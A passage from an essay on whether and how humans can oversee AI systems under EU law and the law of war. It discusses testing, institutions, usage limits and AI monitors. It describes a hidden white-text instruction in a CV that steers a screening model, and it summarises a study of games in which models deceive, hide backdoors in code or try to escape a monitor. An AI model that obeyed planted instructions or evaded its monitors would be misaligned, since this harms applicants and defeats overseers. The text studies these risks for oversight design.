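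Anthropic was better placed to know how its models fail in general, while the department knew more about the weapon, the target area and the enemy. The best response to the declared limitation would have been to test it, which the department could have done without accepting Anthropic's terms. Testing helps with two problems. Blacklisting a company after such a declaration gives other suppliers a reason to withhold their doubts, but a customer who must defer to every such claim has no protection against a company that presents a policy it favours as a technical limit.

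### Testing in the setting of use

One reply to the difficulties above is that nobody needs a full account of a general-purpose model. The recruiter, for example, doesn't need to know whether it can write poetry. If the chain fixes the model's version and prompt, removes its tools and accepts only a score as output, it in effect turns the model into a classifier and can draw up the same kind of table as the software firm did.

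The Pentagon already did something similar with Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department and outside cloud companies evaluated each new model before approving it for operational use. They gave it prompts that imitated real work and compared its behaviour with earlier results and with human answers. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised these tests. A deployed model does not change until someone replaces it, so the results remain valid for that version as long as the work stays the same. The court noted that the government had not explained in the record why such testing would fail to reveal drift or hidden bias.

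This reply is right for a narrow use. Suppose the chain runs 600 old applications through the model and has experienced recruiters judge the results. The model wrongly rejects 9 of the 60 applicants with foreign degrees (15 per cent) and 11 of the other 540 (about 2 per cent). With only 60 cases, the true rate for applicants with foreign degrees could be anywhere from about 7 to 27 per cent, but the recruiter now knows which CVs to read herself. The chain can learn this without anyone explaining how the model works, and even if the developer did not know it.

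But the test covers only the kinds of application the chain put into it, and a general model has abilities that can matter even when nobody means to use them. An applicant might hide a line in white type at the foot of her CV telling the model to rank her first. This wouldn't affect a program that only counts years of experience, but a model that follows written instructions might do what the line says. A test on 600 old CVs from before anyone tried this trick would not reveal the problem. The testers have to know enough about such models in general to think of including doctored CVs.

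Rare failures are also hard to rule out. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system makes a certain mistake less than once in 10,000 cases, testers need about 30,000 cases without that mistake. The chain might have that many old applications, and most recruitment errors don't require such a low rate. An army that wants the same assurance about attacks on civilian vehicles would need 30,000 realistic engagements, and its enemy would try to create situations the tests had not covered.

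## Can the understanding be held by institutions, tools or limits on use?

The argument that superior systems make oversight impossible depends on the premise that nothing may substitute for the overseer's own understanding. In medicine, people routinely accept substitutes. Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although no one can fully explain why it works. They rely on trials that other people ran and a regulator checked, blood tests that show if the level gets too high, and rules on which patients should not take it. For an AI system, the corresponding substitutes are institutions that vouch for it, tests before use, limits on what it may do, and other software that monitors it.

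### Institutions that answer for the system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green proposes that an agency planning to use an algorithm justify both the algorithm and the human oversight of it in a written report. The evidence should include experiments, first with laypeople, since those experiments are quick and reveal many of the problems, and then with the officials who will use the algorithm. The agency would then publish the report, and the public or an accountable body would decide whether to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does this for surveillance technology, which city departments may use only after the city council has discussed it in public and approved it.

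A wrongful arrest in Detroit shows what this could change. Police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to the wrong person. The police chief blamed the investigators, although by his own account the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Under Green's procedure, the chief would have had to defend that figure before his department could use the system. (Green himself would ban police facial recognition altogether.)

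The legal scholar Johann Laux adds that the institutions need checking too. Democracies hold elections and separate powers because officials may be incompetent or corrupt, and Laux wants rules for AI oversight based on the same assumption about overseers. He calls this *institutionalised distrust*. Overseers would have to justify what they do, and the people affected could appeal. Auditors would rotate, because an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. Laux concedes that rotation reduces expertise, since auditors need time to learn how a system fails.

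He also favours group decisions, but thinks the two people required by Article 14's rule on biometric identification are too few to gain much from pooling their judgement. If the two stewards at the stadium made independent errors, they would wrongly confirm only 1 per cent of false matches. But if each also rejects one true match in ten, together they would fail to confirm 19 per cent of true matches. Three stewards deciding by majority would get 2.8 per cent of false matches and 2.8 per cent of true matches wrong. The two-person rule is therefore better where confirming a false match does much more harm than missing a true one, which is probably the situation the lawmakers had in mind.

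An institution cannot take over everything the overseer has to know. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out conditions for effective oversight that include power, self-control, intentions and knowledge. An employer can do a great deal about the first three, but less about knowledge. It can give the overseer the authority to overrule the program and keep her shifts short enough for her to stay alert. It can also avoid making one recruiter responsible both for fairness and for finding the best candidates, since these tasks may conflict.

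The overseer's knowledge need not be perfect, but she has to know that a risk is imminent and which action would avert it. If an employer's tests show that the program misreads foreign diplomas, the tests help only if somebody then handles those diplomas differently. Institutions can therefore hold system understanding, often more than any individual could, but somebody still needs output understanding of the case at hand. Sterz and colleagues also argue that power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible. If they are right, an employer that keeps its test results from the overseer cannot fairly blame her for errors those results would have revealed.

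European law gives institutions a role in oversight but still requires a human overseer. Article 27 of the AI Act will require public bodies and some companies to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it, and to describe how they will oversee it. They need not prove that the oversight works or ask the public for approval. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers who do so must divide responsibility for risk into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and give the people responsible access to information, money and staff. A supermarket chain that uses a recruitment program must still assign a competent person to oversee it.

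Institutions also help least where overseers find a system's output hardest to judge. A ministry can test a credit score on old loans. But if no official can tell whether one fifty-year reservoir plan is better than another, a committee of officials probably can't either.

### Approving what nobody can fully explain

Regulators approve a medicine if trials show that its benefits outweigh its risks, whether or not anyone knows how it works. The trials produce system understanding, such as how many patients improve and who should not take the drug. Doctors read this in the leaflet and combine it with what they know about the patient. They also report side effects after approval, so the regulator can add a warning or withdraw the drug.

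This is a good precedent for the insulin program, because a hospital can count the patients the program harms. It is a weaker precedent for a general-purpose model, because a developer may replace the model twice a year, whereas a lithium tablet is the same substance in the trial and in the pharmacy.

Aircraft are a worse precedent than they seem, because engineers can explain how an airliner works, and certification depends on that explanation. Designers must show that a catastrophic failure of the aircraft's systems is extremely improbable, in practice about one in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence from test flights alone would take three billion hours without such a failure. Designers instead analyse how each component can fail and calculate the chance that several fail together, which nobody can yet do for a large neural network.

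Aviation also shows why certification does not replace the operator's understanding. Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. American regulators certified the aircraft, and the pilots' manual did not mention the software. After two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, regulators required changes to the software and new training for pilots. Certification had given the pilots a reason to trust the aircraft, but not the knowledge they needed to understand what was happening when the nose went down.

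The AI Act also relies on an assessment before sale. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the first harmonised standard under the Act appeared that month and covers quality management, while the others were still in development. The provider's assessment has to cover human oversight, which under Article 14 is meant particularly for risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements, so good test results cannot replace it. AESIA's non-binding guide is more flexible and says that the less a person can oversee a system, the more demanding its verification and governance must be. That is a sensible way to set priorities, but the Act does not let a provider eliminate oversight by testing more.

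The situation in war is similar. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must review whether a new weapon would be lawful to use, but the reviewer cannot know who will be on a particular road when the weapon is used.

### Limits that make the effects foreseeable

A limit on use reduces what anyone has to understand. For example, the hospital could forbid the newer insulin program to change a patient's dose by more than 10 per cent a day without a nurse's approval. The nurse would then know the largest change the program could make overnight, even if she did not know why it made one. But somebody has to choose the right limit. Seven daily increases of 10 per cent nearly double the dose (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95), so the hospital also needs a limit on the total change over a week.

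Limits on use provide only an understanding of a system's effects. The law of war requires this kind of understanding, which is why the ICRC insists on limiting a weapon's targets and the area and duration of its use. Limits play a smaller role under the AI Act, where a narrower system needs less oversight and its overseer has fewer "relevant" limitations to learn.

A provider can sometimes avoid the duty by narrowing what the system is for. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) treat a system's intended purpose as important in deciding whether it is high-risk, and the Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by date. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines treat human involvement as a condition of compliance, so adding a person does not take a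 system out of the high-risk category.

A limit can also depend on how certain the system is. Sterz and colleagues describe programs that return a set of possible answers, chosen so that the set contains the right one with a stated probability, say 95 per cent. If the set has only one answer, the program acts on it. If it has several, a person chooses among them, which has made the joint decisions more accurate for certain tasks. But the guarantee is usually an average over all cases. A diagnostic program could include the right answer for 882 of 900 ordinary patients but only 68 of 100 patients with a rare condition, and still meet the 95 per cent guarantee.

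*The CASE Framework* (2026), a scheme for governing AI agents in companies, makes a general argument for limits. It relies on a law from cybernetics, the study of control, which says that overseers' responses must be at least as varied as the behaviour they regulate. Agents can do more with every tool a company gives them, while a person's capacity stays the same, so the paper argues that unaided oversight fails "mathematically, not managerially". It concludes that the company must restrict the agents, equip the overseers better, or not deploy the agents.

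This conclusion is too strong. If stopping is always safe, a single stop button can handle a million kinds of misbehaviour, and the overseer only has to recognise that something is wrong. The argument applies better to an insulin pump or a power grid, where stopping can cause harm and the right response depends on what has gone wrong.

Limits also give up some of the benefit of a superior system. If officers let a planning program choose only among manoeuvres they already understand, it will never find a better one. Limits on actions also do not cover persuasion. An agent that can only write reports can do almost anything if its manager carries out whatever the reports recommend.

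### AI tools that watch stronger systems

When a system works too quickly or too skilfully for a person to follow, she could have another AI system watch it. The usual version of this idea is *scalable oversight*, in which weaker but trusted AI systems supervise stronger ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how such supervision fares as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini":

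- In *Mafia*, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them.
- In *Debate*, a judge who has not seen the source text decides which of two arguing models is right.
- In *Backdoor Code*, an inspector looks for a flaw that another model has hidden in a program.
- In *Wargames*, a monitor tries to keep a fictional company's AI from escaping over five simulated months.

Engels and colleagues gave each model separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini, using the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is

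1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

They then estimated how these ratings depend on a model's general ability, measured by scores from a website where people compare models' answers. A gap of 400 points means people prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven. At that gap, they estimate that oversight succeeds 51.7 per cent of the time in Debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 10.0 per cent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent in Wargames. The rates fall further as the gap widens. Even the Debate figure is barely better than guessing, which would be right half the time.

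These estimates already assume the best use of a chain, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every check must succeed. Suppose a system has 400 points more general ability than its overseer, but the game favours the overseer enough to make them an even match. A single check then succeeds half the time. With a model of intermediate ability between them, each of the two checks succeeds 76 per cent of the time, and both succeed 58 per cent of the time. But if the system's whole 400-point advantage carries over into the game, a single check succeeds 9 per cent of the time and a chain of two only 6 per cent. A chain therefore helps only if the game already gives the overseer an advantage.

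The results do not show that a person with AI tools would fail nine times in ten, because no human took part, the researchers instructed the Houdinis to deceive, and the models date from early 2025 or before. The hidden flaws were often obvious to human readers. A recruitment program that misreads foreign diplomas does not hide the error, so a much weaker program could find the pattern by counting. The study is more relevant to systems that might work against their overseers, and for these the estimates fall far short of what regulators demand in other fields. Engels and colleagues cite an American limit for nuclear reactors of less than one damaged core in 10,000 years of operation. They also point out that repeated risks add up. If oversight had a 1 per cent chance of failing irreversibly each month, the chance of avoiding such a failure would drop to a half after 69 months.

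Good tools may also go unused. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes the capacity for oversight, which includes monitoring tools, from the oversight an organisation achieves, and notes that a company may go without oversight because of its cost.

Article 14 allows such help up to a point. It requires that "natural persons" can oversee the system, but it mentions interface and interpretation tools and does not exclude those that use AI. A monitor that picks out twenty suspicious rejections for the recruiter to read is plainly acceptable. If it instead corrects the rejections itself while she watches a status light, it may be an excellent safety measure, but no natural person is overseeing the system. Mere agreement from a second program does not satisfy the GDPR either, because the decision is still solely automated.

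A monitor that summarises a long plan for the overseer falls in between. It can give her output understanding, and perhaps system understanding if it also reports where the planner has failed before, but only if the summary is accurate. She therefore has to know when the monitor goes wrong. A monitor helps if it is simpler or easier to test than the planner. Otherwise she has to rely on two systems she does not understand.

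The tool also affects whether an overseer can answer for the result. In a drone-crash experiment, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. An overseer whose monitor gives her only one button to press could reasonably feel the same.

### Four choices for a legislator

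A legislator could keep the duty as it is and accept that it will keep some systems off the market. The best reason to do so is that testers cannot foresee every failure, and someone who understands a system may notice one they missed. A firm duty also gives developers more reason to make understandable systems than a duty with exemptions would. The loss from excluding opaque systems is greatest where one is clearly safer, as with the newer insulin program. It is smaller in war, because a commander who cannot foresee an attack's effects should not launch it anyway.

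Reading the duty as requiring only *functional understanding*, which leaves out the system's reasons, would allow more systems to be used. This reading is close to what Article 14 already says, and an employer can test for such understanding by planting errors. It works for any system whose results somebody can score. But an overseer with only this understanding may be unable to tell that the program marked down one applicant because she was pregnant. For reservoirs and river crossings, this reading hardly makes the duty easier to meet, because nobody knows how well the system performs.

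Moving the duty to organisations would put it where much of the knowledge already is. A supermarket chain can keep test results after its recruiter has left, and pay for experiments that she could never run. The move would also fix a mismatch that Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) identifies in the present law, where automation bias arises at the deployer but only the provider has to enable overseers to be aware of it. There is a risk that knowledge would be so spread across departments that nobody knows enough to stop a bad decision. The legislator could reduce this risk by requiring a named manager to confirm that the test results have reached the people who handle the cases. A commander's duty to judge an attack cannot move in this way, because someone has to make that judgement about a particular place and time.

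The legislator could also drop the duty for some uses and make whoever profits from the system pay for the harm. Courts would then not have to decide what anyone understood. If a hospital owed 200,000 euros for each patient harmed, the older insulin program would cost it 20 million euros per 50,000 patients and the newer one 1 million, so it would choose the newer one without a regulator's intervention.

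Liability works less well for people who never learn that a program wronged them, or who cannot prove it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes that in February 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made such wrongs easier to prove, and that it has proposed no successor. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software sold after 9 December 2026, but it compensates for death, injury and damage to property or data, not for a lost job. Money is also a poor remedy for the families of people killed by an autonomous weapon, even if they can find a court that will hear them.

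The choices also differ in what they leave to the person affected:

| Choice | Who can answer for a mistake | Does she get a human decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the duty | The overseer, the provider and the deployer, each for their own part | Not necessarily |
| Require functional understanding | The overseer, for relying on the system but not for its reasons | Not necessarily |
| Move it to organisations | The managers who approved the system | Only if the organisation assigns someone to her case |
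| Rely on liability | Whoever has to pay, even if they can explain nothing | Only if another law gives her that right |

Even the strictest choice does not guarantee a human decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* points out that an overseer can intervene but is not a necessary link in each decision. If a bank refuses someone a loan, the overseer may never have seen her file. A legislator who thinks the applicant is entitled to a human decision has to say so separately.

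Green suggests choosing the cases by how much discretion a decision needs, for instance because its goals conflict, and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in tests. Where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most of the deciding. Where a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In the remaining cases, he would leave the decision to people unless experiments show that the algorithm helps them. Under this approach, a program could set insulin doses, but a head teacher would decide whether to expel a pupil, however well a program predicted the pupil's behaviour.

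Using human decisions can reduce accuracy. If a program gets 20 of 1,000 benefit claims wrong and officials would get 50 wrong, giving every claim to an official adds 30 errors. A right to a human decision on request adds far fewer. If 100 typical claimants use it, officials make about 5 errors on those claims and the program makes 18 on the rest, for a total of 23. The total could fall below 20, because people whom the program has wrongly refused are more likely to request a human decision.
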